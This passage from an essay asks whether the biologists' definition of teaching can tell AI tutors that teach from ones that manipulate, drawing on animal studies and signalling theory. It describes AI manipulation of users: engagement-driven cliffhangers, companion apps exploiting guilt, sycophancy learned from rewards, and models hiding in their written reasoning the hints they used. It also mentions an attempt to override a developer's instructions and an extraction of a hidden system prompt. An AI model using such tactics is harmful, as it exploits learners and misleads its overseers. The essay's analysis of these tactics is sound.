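# Teaching or manipulation: can the biologists' definition of teaching be used to judge AI tutors?

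## An AI tutor that shapes its learner, and the question this raises

Biologists say that an animal teaches when it changes its behaviour in front of an inexperienced companion, gains nothing from the change at the time, and so helps the companion to learn. An animal manipulates another when it changes the other's behaviour in a way that benefits itself. Neither word, as biologists use it, implies intent. An AI tutor is an AI system, usually a language model with special instructions or training, whose stated job is to help a person learn. It is designed to withhold answers, give hints and praise effort, so either word could apply to it. The definition of teaching that the biologists Tim Caro and Marc Hauser proposed in 1992 is one possible way to decide which word fits.

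### Three tutors and one algebra problem

A ninth-grade student has to find the dimensions of a rectangular garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and covers 40 square metres, and asks a chat tutor to solve the problem outright. The case comes from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first draft of the company's rules for how its models should behave. In OpenAI's version, the tutoring product's developer has told the model to give hints rather than the solution, and the student tells the model to ignore that instruction.

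Suppose three tutors receive the request. The *answering tutor* lets w stand for the width, writes w(w + 3) = 40, rearranges this to (w − 5)(w + 8) = 0, discards the negative root and reports a garden of 5 metres by 8. The *hinting tutor* asks the student how to turn the description into an equation. If the student is stuck, it suggests a letter for the width, then asks what the length would be in terms of that letter. Each hint gives away a little more than the last. The *engagement tutor* gives the same hints, but it saves its warmest praise for when the student's replies grow short. When the student types that dinner is ready, it mentions a trick to this problem that hardly anyone notices and offers to show it in a minute.

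OpenAI presents a reply that gives the student hints as ideal and one that gives the answer as non-ideal. It bases this judgment on the rule that the model should follow the developer when the developer's and user's instructions conflict. This reasoning does not depend on whether the student learns more from hints.

AI tutors that give hints are already in wide use. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT setting that offers guiding questions, hints and quizzes instead of quick answers. When a student demands the answer, ChatGPT reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn, as Axios reported in *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), but the student can switch the setting off mid-conversation.

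The engagement tutor is hypothetical, but existing apps use its techniques. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. They had a language model play the user, exchange a few messages and say goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells to the most-downloaded apps, 37% of the replies used one of six recurring tactics, including appeals to guilt and hints of something interesting still to come. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, drove the effect.

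These figures come from apps that sell companionship, so they don't show how common such tactics are in education. Milder forms also appear in general-purpose products. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in its release notes that it had reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", in one ChatGPT model. Ennion (2025), in *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*, warns that developers are releasing tutoring tools ahead of the research, and that commercial priorities may be driving the design more than pedagogy is.

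The hinting tutor and the engagement tutor both hold back something the student asked for, and both reward some of the student's actions and not others. Both also steer, meaning they change what a user does or believes toward some outcome, which may or may not leave the user more capable. The student could probably not tell them apart for the first several messages. What would make one of them a teacher?

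### Why a biologist's definition is attractive

An obvious answer is that a teacher intends the pupil to learn. In *How to learn about teaching*, Kline (2015) calls such definitions mentalistic and distinguishes them from two other kinds. Culture-based definitions, common in anthropology, are modelled on the Western classroom and define teaching as an activity that the participants themselves regard as teaching. They are little help here, because the engagement tutor is also called a tutor and its user accepts the label. Functionalist definitions are based on the observable causes and outcomes of a behaviour, not on the teacher's state of mind.

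Biologists adopted the functionalist approach because the mentalistic one had stalled. Early definitions were modelled on schoolteachers and stressed the intention to educate. As Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues (2008) explain in *Lessons from animal teaching*, this in effect restricted teaching to humans, because intentions are so hard to infer in other species. Caro and Hauser (1992), in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?*, argued that natural selection could favour guided instruction even in an animal that cannot attribute mental states to its pupil. Under their definition, here called the teaching criterion, the demonstrator (the individual whose behaviour is supposed to help) must act differently before a naive observer, it must lose something by doing so or at least gain nothing immediately, and the observer must learn sooner or better as a result.

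Alex Thornton, who studied meerkats, said in Discover Wildlife's *Can animals teach?* that "meerkats teach, despite not being clever." Adults bring young pups dead or disabled scorpions and give older pups intact ones, but they respond to the sound of the pups' begging calls rather than judging each pup's skill. When researchers played recordings of older pups' calls to groups that had only young pups, the adults began to bring live prey that the pups could not handle. Pups still learn from being given prey this way. Those that received extra practice on live, stingless scorpions later outperformed siblings that had received dead ones.

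The difficulty about intentions returns in a different form with language models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on "scheming" by AI systems, which means covertly pursuing goals that people do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Several of the ape researchers believed that their animals were composing sentences. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without knowing it. He also suggested, more mundanely, that the apes may simply have kept signing until they got a treat. Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions and for less mentalistic language where the evidence does not require it, though they do not deny that AI systems might scheme.

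Unlike an ape, a language model can write about its motives, but what it writes is poor evidence of them. Summerfield and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers slipped models a hint to the right answer to a test question. The models frequently switched to that answer, but they mentioned the hint in their written reasoning in only 20 to 30% of cases. If someone asked the engagement tutor why it had brought up the trick just before dinner, it might well reply that it wanted to help, but that reply would not establish its motive.

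The teaching criterion avoids this problem because a researcher can, in principle, check all three of its parts from outside. AI researchers have borrowed some of the idea. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes teaching as a form of social learning in which capable agents change their behaviour to help their students learn better. This description includes the criterion's requirements of changed behaviour and learning, but not its requirement of a cost.

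### Fitness, function and two kinds of definition

Understanding the cost requires some evolutionary theory. Fitness is an individual's success in passing on its genes, roughly the number of its offspring that survive to breed. Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that raise fitness become more common over generations. A behaviour's function is the effect for which selection has favoured it.

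Teaching is a puzzle on this account, because the teacher pays and the pupil benefits. One solution is inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives along with its own reproduction, and gives each relative a weight according to how closely the two are related. Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, states when selection will favour a costly act of help:

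c < br

Here c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Full siblings have r = ½, so an animal that gives up the equivalent of one offspring to teach a full sibling must bring that sibling the equivalent of more than two.

Hoppitt and colleagues apply the rule to teaching and point out that the benefit, b, is only the improvement over what the pupil would have learned anyway, alone or by watching others. They suggest that this is why teaching seems to be rare in chimpanzees. A young chimpanzee feeds beside its mother for years and is good at learning by observation, so active instruction would add little. A meerkat pup has far less to observe, because foraging adults eat scorpions almost as soon as they catch them.

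The teacher may also recover directly what it loses by teaching. Meerkat pups that learn to hunt early need less feeding, which saves the adults work. So a behaviour can leave the teacher worse off at first but better off over a season, and selection would be unlikely to maintain it otherwise. An AI tutor has no offspring or siblings, so it has no relatedness value (r) to put into the formula. But we can still ask who loses and who gains from its behaviour, over what period, and compared with what the tutor would have done with no learner present.

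Hoppitt and colleagues also distinguish what teaching is from how to detect it. They define teaching conceptually as behaviour adapted to the transmission of knowledge or skills. Caro and Hauser's criterion is an operational definition, used to identify teaching in the field. Like a diagnostic test for a disease, it can produce both false positives and false negatives. Caro and Hauser designed it to keep false positives low, so it will miss real cases of teaching in which the behaviour also benefits the teacher immediately.

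The cowbird shows why function matters to the conceptual definition. When a female brown-headed cowbird hears a song she prefers, she strokes her wings, which rewards the male, and he then sings that song more. Hoppitt and colleagues do not count this as teaching, because the wing stroke has another function, in courtship. The engagement tutor's praise raises a similar doubt, because it may reinforce good algebra, but that may not be its function.

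### Where a chat model's behaviour comes from

To identify the function of a tutor's praise, we need to know how the tutor came to give it. Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and so acquires language and much factual knowledge. Developers then train it on ratings or rewards. People or other models judge its replies, or a program checks them (for a correct answer to a sum, say), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Finally, the maker of a product places written instructions before each conversation, which the user usually can't see.

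Developers can introduce written principles at the middle stage. OpenAI intended its first Model Spec to guide the people who train models on human feedback. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss a comparable document, the constitution Anthropic uses to train its model Claude. Training does not make a model follow such a document exactly, and OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect it.

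At its launch, study mode belonged to the last stage. OpenAI wrote the mode's instructions with teachers and other specialists, accepted that the resulting behaviour would be somewhat inconsistent, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Willison (2025) prompted ChatGPT to print the instructions, which include "Guide users, don't just give answers."

Training on rewards resembles natural selection in that behaviour persists because of its effects. The relevant effect is the one the reward measures, which may differ from the one the developer had in mind. De Freitas and colleagues trace sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and echoing their beliefs, to reinforcement learning on consumers' preferences. This can happen without anyone instructing the model to flatter users. Similarly, an engagement tutor could arise because its maker instructed it to keep students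 talking, or because training rewarded return visits until the tutor began to use cliffhangers.

*Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* points out that functional definitions fit behaviour that has been selected for its outcomes, whether genetically or culturally, but that many human teachers simply act on a belief about what will help, which may be false. Study mode, the hinting tutor, began closer to the second pattern. Its instructions were based on learning-science research and expert judgement, and had not been selected because students later did better at algebra. A strict functionalist would hesitate to say that such hints have the function of teaching yet, even if everyone involved sincerely meant them to.

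### Two senses of manipulation

In biology, "manipulation" means changing another's behaviour to the actor's benefit and, in a narrower definition, also at the other's expense, with no blame implied. Manipulation in the ethical sense wrongs a person, on most accounts because the influence is hidden or because it bypasses or disregards the person's reasoning. De Freitas and colleagues use the word in something close to the ethical sense when they describe apps that exploit emotional vulnerability to override a user's decision to leave.

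A tutor's behaviour can fit one sense without fitting the other. A human tutor who charges by the hour and teaches well gains whenever a pupil returns. This may satisfy the broad biological sense, but the tutor has done the pupil no wrong. Another tutor might invent an exam to frighten a lazy pupil into revising. That tutor gains nothing and the pupil may learn a good deal, but still has a fair complaint about being deceived.

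Much confusion comes from switching between the biological and ethical senses of manipulation. Someone might argue that a tutor manipulates students because the company behind it profits when they return, and that it therefore wrongs them. This argument switches from the biological sense to the ethical one when it concludes that students are wronged. It is just as easy to switch in the other direction and conclude that a language model cannot manipulate anyone because it has no provable intentions. Even if the ethical sense required an intention, the biological sense does not, and a cliffhanger can keep a student from dinner whether or not the tutor intends it.

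OpenAI's first Model Spec includes a default rule that the model should inform rather than influence, and should not try to change anyone's mind. It also presents as ideal a tutor that declines a student's plain request in order to lead the student somewhere else. Most people would probably accept both, which suggests that they already distinguish acceptable from unacceptable steering, though they have not said how.

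To judge whether the teaching criterion can distinguish between these tutors, we need to ask whether it sorts the clear cases correctly and which cases it leaves undecided. It should include a hinting tutor whose students learn to solve algebra problems sooner, and exclude a system that only keeps them typing. The answering tutor is harder to classify, because people can learn from a worked solution. The engagement tutor is harder still, because it gives the same hints as the hinting tutor, and a student who stays for the cliffhanger may also learn some algebra.

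## The biologists' definition of teaching, clause by clause

Hoppitt and colleagues reprint Caro and Hauser's definition of teaching in full. An actor, A, teaches if it "modifies its behaviour only in the presence of a naïve observer", B, and does this "at some cost or at least without obtaining an immediate benefit for itself". In doing so, A encourages or punishes B's behaviour, gives B experience or sets B an example. As a result, B gains knowledge or a skill earlier in life, more quickly or more efficiently than it otherwise might, or learns something it would never have learned alone.

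We can call the requirements of changed behaviour, cost and learning the *behaviour clause*, the *cost clause* and the *learning clause*. The list of methods in the middle of the definition, which later summaries usually omit, shows how broadly Caro and Hauser meant the word "teaching". In *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?* they sorted the animal cases into "opportunity teaching", in which adults give the young a chance to practise, and "coaching", in which adults encourage or punish what the young do. Teaching in this sense can therefore be unpleasant for the pupil. The teacher also does not have to notice how the pupil's skill is changing, although earlier researchers had assumed this was necessary.

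The definition also doesn't require B to benefit from what it learns, although most readers would assume that it does. Suppose an ant slowly and carefully led a nestmate to a food source that had just run out. The nestmate would know the route and the leader would have lost time, so all three clauses would hold. Hoppitt and colleagues added the word "useful" when they turned the criterion into the headings of a table, where they asked for evidence that the pupil learns "useful skills or knowledge".

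Biologists have had little reason to worry about this gap, because natural selection tends to close it. *The evolution of teaching* (Thornton and Raihani, 2008) argues that selection favours teaching only if it eventually benefits the teacher, so ants that habitually taught each other useless routes would not keep the habit for many generations. But this condition requires a benefit only for the teacher. In most animal cases the pupil is a relative or a future helper, so whatever is good for the teacher is usually good for the pupil too, but where their interests diverge, the learning clause does not protect the pupil.

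### Changed behaviour

The behaviour clause excludes inadvertent social learning, in which a naive animal learns from others that are behaving as they would without it. Hoppitt and colleagues give the example of black rats in Israel, some of which strip the scales from pine cones to reach the seeds. Naive adults do not work out how to do this, but pups raised by a mother or foster mother that strips cones do learn it, apparently by stealing cones that she has partly opened. Experimenters can also train adults by giving them a series of cones with fewer and fewer scales already removed. The cones that pups steal work much like a graded set of exercises, but nothing suggests that the mother eats differently because pups are there, so she is not teaching.

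To test the clause, a field worker has to compare how the same animal behaves with and without naive companions. Comparing parents with childless adults is not enough, because the parents are usually older. One comparison is enough if the supposed lesson is a single fact, such as the meaning of a call. If it is a skill that takes months to develop, the field worker also has to check whether the adults' behaviour changes as the young improve. The best-known study of teaching in mammals, on meerkats, used more than 2,000 hours of observations over 22 months.

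That study, *Teaching in Wild Meerkats* (Thornton and McAuliffe, 2006), found that recorded calls of older pups make adults bring live prey to young ones. The journalist Susan Milius explains that foraging adults often cannot see the pups but can still hear them, which gave the researchers the idea of using recordings. In groups with older pups, recorded calls of young pups made the adults deliver more of their prey dead. Because the pups themselves had not changed, the adults could not have been responding to the season or the pups' size.

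The word "only" in the behaviour clause causes some difficulty. A honeybee that has found food performs a waggle dance, which shows other bees the direction of the food, but bees will also dance on an empty dance floor, so the dance fails the clause if we read it literally. Hoppitt and colleagues reply that the dance happens only in a setting where other workers would reliably watch it, and they count it as a strong case of teaching. This relaxation of the clause is reasonable, but it replaces a comparison anyone can make, between an animal with a pupil and the same animal without one, with a judgement about the setting where the behaviour normally occurs. The same judgement is needed for any teacher that never acts without a pupil.

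### Cost

Caro and Hauser included the cost clause to exclude behaviour that serves some other purpose. For example, a carnivore might give its young live prey only to save itself the trouble of killing it. If so, adults should give live prey only to offspring old enough to kill it. Meerkats also give live prey to pups that regularly lose it, so this explanation fails.

The cost may be time, food, danger or energy. A meerkat can kill a scorpion with a single bite, but if it delivers the scorpion alive, it has to stay and watch, nudge the scorpion towards a pup that ignores it, and chase the scorpion if it escapes. Adults recapture escaped prey about a quarter of the time, according to Science News Explores' *Feeding School for Meerkats*. These costs are modest, since researchers found no effect on the adults' weight.

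Information about costs can also count against a claim of teaching. In 1963 the zoologist R. F. Ewer suggested that meerkats teach pups what to eat by letting them take food straight from the adult's mouth. But young helpers that are still growing do this disproportionately often, whereas one would expect teaching mostly from the animals best able to bear the cost. There is also no clear sign that the young helpers reserve it for unfamiliar prey. It is probably just a way to feed a pup at little cost to the helper.

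The most exact measurement of a teacher's cost comes from ants. Franks and Richardson (2006), in *Teaching in tandem-running ants*, studied a species in which an ant that knows where food is leads a nestmate there, with the follower close behind. Richardson filmed laboratory colonies with a sugar solution about 15 centimetres from the nest, as Science News' *Little Professor* describes. A leader took about four times as long to reach the sugar with a follower as it did alone. Much of the delay came from the follower, which kept stopping and looping as if to look around. The leader ran on quickly only after the follower tapped it with its antennae. When the experimenters removed the follower and tapped the leader with a hair, two or more taps a second were enough to keep it going, according to the University of Bristol's *Nature paper: Ants teach each other a lesson*.

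The leader does gain something from the run, because a second ant can help carry the food home. But this probably doesn't explain the slow pace, because the ants have a quicker way to bring help. A leader sometimes carries its nestmate to the food, which is three times faster than a tandem run, according to Live Science's *Ant School*. The carried ant does not learn the way, perhaps because it travels upside down and facing backwards.

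Hoppitt and colleagues add evidence from related ants moving to a new nest. At first, the ants use both tandem runs and carrying. Once the population at the new nest reaches a critical size, the tandem runs stop and workers carry the remaining ants. Tandem running, the slower method, ends when enough workers know the route, as one would expect if its function is to teach the route. This evidence comes from comparing two ways of moving an ant, only one of which lets the ant learn, and could not have come from measuring the leader's lost time.

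### Learning

The learning clause excludes a display from which the pupil learns nothing, however much effort or risk it involves. It is the hardest of the three clauses to test, because young animals get better at most things as they grow, even without teaching, and the improvement can take months to show. Of the 60 studies that Thornton and Raihani reviewed in 2008, only four provided strong evidence that pupils learned because of what the supposed teacher did.

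One method is to withhold the teaching. In laboratory experiments, kittens that met live prey in their mother's presence became better hunters than kittens that met it alone. Withholding teaching is rarely possible or ethical in the wild, so researchers have provided extra lessons themselves. In the meerkat study, the pups that later outperformed their siblings had received four live, stingless scorpions a day for three days. The siblings had received dead scorpions or the same weight of hard-boiled egg. Comparing siblings kept age and parentage similar across the groups, and the egg and dead scorpions showed that food alone did not produce the improvement. The experiment does not show how much pups gain from the amount of practice adults normally provide.

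The ant evidence is weaker on this clause, which requires the pupil to acquire knowledge or skill. Scientific American's *Teacher Ants Show Students the Way to Food* reports that followers found the food over a minute sooner than ants searching alone, but this shows only that a guide helps while it is present. Better evidence is that followers took a more direct route back to the nest than their leaders had taken before the tandem run, and that many of them went on to lead others. Even so, Hoppitt and colleagues graded the evidence of learning as moderate, because no experiment had shown that a former follower finds the food faster on a later trip.

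### Feeding the young, and other errors

Hoppitt and colleagues endorse the criterion with one reservation, which concerns parents that feed their young. A parent that brings food changes its behaviour because its offspring are there, it gives up time or food, and the offspring may acquire a preference for what they eat. Feeding can therefore meet all three clauses. Yet it may well have evolved simply because it nourishes the young, and parents would benefit from it even if the young learned nothing. The cost clause excludes behaviour that benefits the demonstrator immediately, but it cannot exclude behaviour that uses up the demonstrator's time or food and helps the young in some way other than teaching them.

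As a remedy, they propose that if a behaviour would raise the tutor's inclusive fitness even when the pupil learned nothing, there must also be evidence that selection has modified it to promote learning. Ordinary feeding does not meet this requirement, but the way meerkats feed their pups does, because nutrition does not explain why adults move from dead scorpions to live ones that a pup may lose. The requirement brings the operational test closer to the conceptual definition of teaching, as behaviour adapted to pass on knowledge or skills, but makes the test harder to apply. An observer can record a change in behaviour, a loss of time and an improvement in skill, but has to infer a history of selection from signs such as graded difficulty or the choice of a slower method.

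The criterion can also miss real teaching. Kline notes that Thornton and Raihani raised this problem and proposed a set of key characteristics instead. In their view, teaching is a form of cooperation whose payoff depends on how the pupil responds. It functions to promote learning and requires coordination between a giver and a receiver of information. By classing teaching as cooperation, they include the benefit to the pupil that the 1992 text lacks. But Kline also points out that the list gives field workers no instructions for recognising these characteristics, and such guidance was the main attraction of the original definition.

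Byrne and Rapaport went further in 2011, arguing that the criterion is too restrictive, misses teaching that corrects the failings of individual slow learners, and holds back research into the mental basis of human teaching. If a mother steps in only when one of her offspring falls behind, the average youngster gains nothing from her, and the one she helps may still end up slower than its siblings. A simple comparison between them could even suggest that her help does harm.

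Thornton and McAuliffe (2012), in *Teaching can teach us a lot*, replied that researchers can apply the criterion to individuals as well as to populations. They welcomed more work on how animals teach, but saw no need to relax the criterion for whether animals teach. The reply seems right in principle, because the learning clause compares what a pupil learned with what that pupil would have learned without help. But nobody can observe the same youngster both with and without help, so teaching will often remain unproven in the case of a slow learner.

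Whether some species teach may also stay undecided because the experiments would be impractical. Observers suspect that adult killer whales teach their young to strand themselves on beaches to catch seals. Hoppitt and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could test whales with the kind of experiment that settled the question for meerkats and ants.

### Feedback, telling and intent

Franks and Richardson thought that the 1992 criterion was too weak. "True teaching always involves feedback in both directions," Franks told Scientific American, and their ants met this requirement because the follower's taps controlled the leader's pace. According to National Wildlife Federation's *Do Animals Teach?*, critics then claimed that a teacher must also know how much its student knows. Thornton, who said that many people were affronted by the idea of ants teaching, accused the critics of having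 "moved the goal posts". Franks and Richardson responded with another study, in which they interrupted tandem runs and varied the quality of the destination. How much a leader invested in a run depended on the time it had already spent, the quality of the destination and the follower's speed.

Meerkats show that teaching does not require close feedback about skill. Adults watch the pups to some degree, but relying on begging calls works well enough because a pup's voice changes at about the same time as its abilities.

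Feedback is not sufficient for teaching either. A mother hen pecks at the ground and calls to attract her chicks to good food, and calls more intensely when they eat something unpalatable, so she is responding to an error. But Hoppitt and colleagues rate the evidence of cost to the hen and learning by the chicks as weak, and they note that the display may simply keep chicks from eating something harmful at that moment. Feedback is therefore best treated as one sign among others that a behaviour functions as teaching.

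A separate dispute concerns what the pupil learns. Leadbeater, Raine and Chittka (2006), in *Social learning*, described the ant experiments as perhaps the most highly controlled study of animal teaching to date, but asked how teaching formally differs from other communication and wanted to reserve the word for passing on "skills, concepts, rules and strategies". An animal that informs another of a fact, such as where food is, would merely be telling, so the meerkats would count as teachers but the ants would not. The psychologists Csibra and Gergely draw a similar line, which Kline illustrates with tigers. Conveying that tigers are always dangerous is teaching, because the knowledge applies generally, but conveying that there is a tiger behind you is not.

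Hoppitt and colleagues reject the restriction for two reasons. First, much of what human teachers do would count as telling, unless biologists held animals to a stricter standard than people. Second, the boundary is hard to find, because an animal that learns where one item of food lies may also learn that food of that kind is good to eat. Adult golden lion tamarins, small Brazilian monkeys, for example, sometimes call a youngster to a spot where prey is hidden and leave the youngster to find it. Troisi, Hoppitt and colleagues (2018), in *Food-Offering Calls in Wild Golden Lion Tamarins*, point out that the spots vary, from knotholes to curled dead leaves. They think juveniles probably learn which kinds of place hide prey, even though each call indicates only one place.

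Even meerkat teaching is hard to class as passing on either knowledge or skill. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying*, a 2025 paper on human origins, classes it as the transmission of "know-what" rather than "know-how". The adults show the pups what to hunt by giving them safe versions of the prey, but they do not show them how to hunt it. The pups' technique does improve, as the experiment with stingless scorpions demonstrated, but they develop it by practising. The 1992 text covers both knowledge and skills, so the learning clause does not depend on which of the two the pups gain. For the same reason, a tutor that only tells a student the dimensions of one garden could satisfy the clause.

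Psychologists often prefer the mentalistic definition, which requires an intention to help another learn. Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023), in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, compare it with the functional definition and find that the two cover largely the same human behaviour. They differ mainly on failed teaching. A person who sincerely tries to explain something to a novice who learns nothing has taught under the mentalistic definition but not the functional one. An ant that leads a nestmate to sugar has taught only under the functional definition.

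The argument for the mentalistic view is that teachers must recognise ignorance before they can address it. Kline cites several studies in which children who were better at understanding other people's beliefs also taught more, or taught more effectively. But Kline objects that teaching behaviour has adaptive value while the intention to teach has none in itself, and that some animals teach without any human-like understanding of other minds.

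There is also a practical objection, which some experiments with children illustrate. Brandl and colleagues describe three-year-olds who had taught another child a game and were then asked whether he had learned it. They tended to say, in effect, that he must have learned it because they had taught him. Four- and five-year-olds looked instead at how well he played. The learning clause likewise requires biologists to judge whether a pupil has learned by what the pupil does.

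Researchers who study teaching among people sometimes omit the cost clause. *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, a 2026 study of hunter-gatherers and pastoralists in Ethiopia, defines teaching as modifying one's behaviour to help someone else learn. This makes sense where observers can talk to the people involved and have other ways to find out what a behaviour is for. Researchers who study animals have to rely more on the cost clause to work that out.

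### The species that meet the criterion

Whiten and Rutz (2025), in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, describe the functional definition as the one that animal studies typically follow, and mention candidate cases in mammals, birds and insects. The number of species that satisfy it depends on how strictly one reads the clauses. The table gives the grades that Hoppitt and colleagues assigned in 2008. They listed only animals for which they considered the evidence of changed behaviour adequate, and they rated that evidence strong in every case.

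| Animal | Behaviour | Evidence of cost | Evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meerkat | Brings pups dead, then disabled, then intact prey | Strong | Strong |
| Pied babbler (a bird) | Makes a "purr" call when feeding nestlings | Strong | Strong |
| Honeybee | Dances to indicate food | Strong | Strong |
| Tandem-running ant | Leads a nestmate to food | Strong | Moderate |
| Cheetah | Releases live prey for cubs | Strong | Plausible, not proven |
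| Domestic cat | Releases live prey for kittens | Plausible, not proven | Strong |
| Tamarins and marmosets | Call the young to food | Plausible, not proven | Plausible, not proven |
| Domestic hen | Calls and pecks to direct chicks to food | Weak | Weak |

Ten years later, Troisi and colleagues counted four species that met all three clauses: the ants, the meerkats, the pied babblers and the superb fairywren, an Australian bird. Fairywren mothers teach their unhatched chicks what Discover Wildlife calls a "vocal password". Honeybees are not among the four, although Hoppitt and colleagues had graded them as strong on every clause. Brandl and colleagues also include golden lion tamarins among the species in which biologists have documented teaching.

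It is less certain that tamarins belong on the list. Troisi and colleagues note that nobody has measured what the calls cost the adults. Their own experiment tested the learning clause by giving five wild groups a box of sliced banana and playing recorded food-offering calls to three of them. Six months later they brought back the box without the calls, to see whether any difference between juveniles that had heard the calls and those that hadn't had lasted. This is the right design for the question, but only seven juveniles took part, four of them in the groups that heard the calls, and the researchers advise caution.

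Chimpanzees are the most disputed case. Hoppitt and colleagues thought that chimpanzees did not teach. Musgrave, Morgan and colleagues (*Tool transfers are a form of teaching among chimpanzees*, 2016) later examined 224 hours of video from termite nests in the Republic of Congo. They found 96 cases of one chimpanzee taking over another's fishing probe, a plant stem used to draw out termites. For the transfers they could analyse, nearly all from mother to offspring, they compared the 30 seconds before with the 30 seconds after. Donors inserted a probe 1.8 fewer times on average afterwards and fed 2.7 fewer times. Recipients did each about 2.8 times more.

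In September 2026, Sánchez-Megías, Barciela and colleagues reported similar results from Senegal in *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours*. They recorded 33 transfers of tools for gathering ants, termites and algae. In one, a mother left her stick standing in an ant nest and fetched her wandering infant, who pulled out the stick and ate the ants. The researchers conclude that transfers from skilled to inexperienced chimpanzees meet the 1992 criterion, except those in which the recipient merely picked up an abandoned tool.

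The evidence that donors lose something by handing over tools is fairly good, but the evidence that recipients learn is not. A chimpanzee with a tool will use tools more than one without, whether or not it is learning, and half a minute is too short to tell the difference. Musgrave and colleagues acknowledge that only long-term studies could show how transfers affect the growth of skill. It is also somewhat doubtful that the transfers in Senegal meet the behaviour clause, because recipients initiated all but one of them and 10 of the 33 recipients were adults. A clear demonstration would need to show that young chimpanzees whose mothers hand over more tools become competent earlier than others, after accounting for differences in age and opportunities to watch.

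The chimpanzees also show that requiring a cost would have an odd result. Some mothers in Congo brought a spare probe to the termite nest, or split their own lengthwise and gave half away. They could keep fishing, and on some occasions they lost nothing measurable by the transfer. If the clause required an actual loss, planning ahead would count against a mother as a teacher. She still qualifies only because Caro and Hauser's definition requires that the teacher either bear a cost or gain no immediate benefit.

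## What behavioural ecologists mean by manipulation

Behavioural ecologists, who study how natural selection shapes what animals do, began to use the word "manipulation" in an argument about signals. *Honest Signaling* (Hurd, 2010) describes an older view, in which a sender broadcasts its internal state, the receiver responds appropriately and both benefit. That view became hard to defend in the 1970s, when biologists asked how selection acts on individuals and their genes, because honest signalling can put the sender at a disadvantage. A weak fighter that signals its weakness encourages its opponent to carry on, and a chick that signals it is less hungry than its siblings gets less food.

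In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that signals do not exist to inform anyone. *Communication* (Billings and Blumstein, 2019) lists Dawkins and Krebs's definition alongside seven later ones. Under the 1978 definition, communication occurs when a sender does something that selection has apparently shaped to act on a receiver's senses "so that the receiver's behavior changes to the advantage of the sender". The definition does not specify whether the receiver gains or loses.

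Billings and Blumstein object that it also treats the receiver as passive, although selection acts on receivers too. An animal that regularly loses by responding to a signal will tend to leave fewer offspring than one that ignores it. Krebs and Dawkins added the receiver's role in 1984, describing the receiver as a "mind-reader". They meant only that it uses small signs to predict what another animal will do next, whether or not it has any concept of other minds.

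Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, illustrates the two roles with dogs. A dog that notices an opponent's bared teeth can flee before the bite. Once dogs respond this way, a dog without the strength or inclination to fight can drive off a rival by baring its teeth. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, thought that manipulation commonly starts like this, because an animal that reads another's behaviour gives the animal being read "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". A tutor could similarly exploit a student's readiness to follow hints, because following them usually helps the student.

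### Who gains from the response

Noble sorts signals by how the receiver's response affects each party's fitness. The table lists the three combinations in which at least one party gains, and shows whether each counts as manipulation in each of the two biological senses.

| Who gains | Example | Broad sense: the sender gains | Narrow sense: the sender gains and the receiver loses |
|---|---|---|---|
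| Both | A honeybee's dance directs its hive-mates to nectar | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Only the sender | A weak dog bares its teeth and scares a stronger one away from food | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Only the receiver | An animal calls others to a small supply of food and has to share it | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

In the remaining combination, which Noble labels "spite", both lose, and selection favours neither the signal nor the response.

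Accounts of Dawkins and Krebs's work include both senses. Hurd describes their manipulators in the narrow sense, as getting receivers to act against their own interests. But Noble points out that Krebs and Dawkins also recognised manipulation in the broad sense, which includes cases where the receiver benefits, as when a pack hunter recruits a companion to bring down prey too large for either alone.

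In the broad sense, all evolved teaching is manipulation. A teacher changes what its pupil does, since no one could observe learning that left the pupil's behaviour unchanged. Thornton and Raihani argued that selection maintains teaching only if the teacher eventually benefits. The cost clause doesn't alter this conclusion, because a teacher can lose at the time and still gain later.

Someone who asks whether a tutor is teaching *or* manipulating must mean manipulation in either the narrow sense or the ethical one. The narrow sense does distinguish the usual cases, because a meerkat pup gains from its lesson, while a dog that flees a bluff loses a meal. But the distinction depends on teacher and pupil sharing interests, and a parent that moulds its offspring for its own reproductive ends may not share theirs.

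Which row a signal belongs in also depends on how gains and losses are counted. An animal that calls others to its food loses part of a meal, but it may gain overall during its lifetime if the others are its offspring or will return the favour. Noble remarks that kin selection and reciprocity have "no mystical effect" on signalling. They simply change the long-term payoffs until both sides benefit. A classification therefore has to state the period it covers and whose gains it counts. The best-studied deceiver among birds shows how much these choices can affect the classification.

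### The drongo's alarms

The fork-tailed drongo is an African bird that catches insects and steals food from other species. Its victims in the Kalahari Desert include pied babblers and meerkats, both of which teach their young. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* describes how the zoologist Tom Flower followed 50 individually ringed drongos for eleven months. Stolen food made up about a quarter of their diet, and half of the thefts involved a false alarm.

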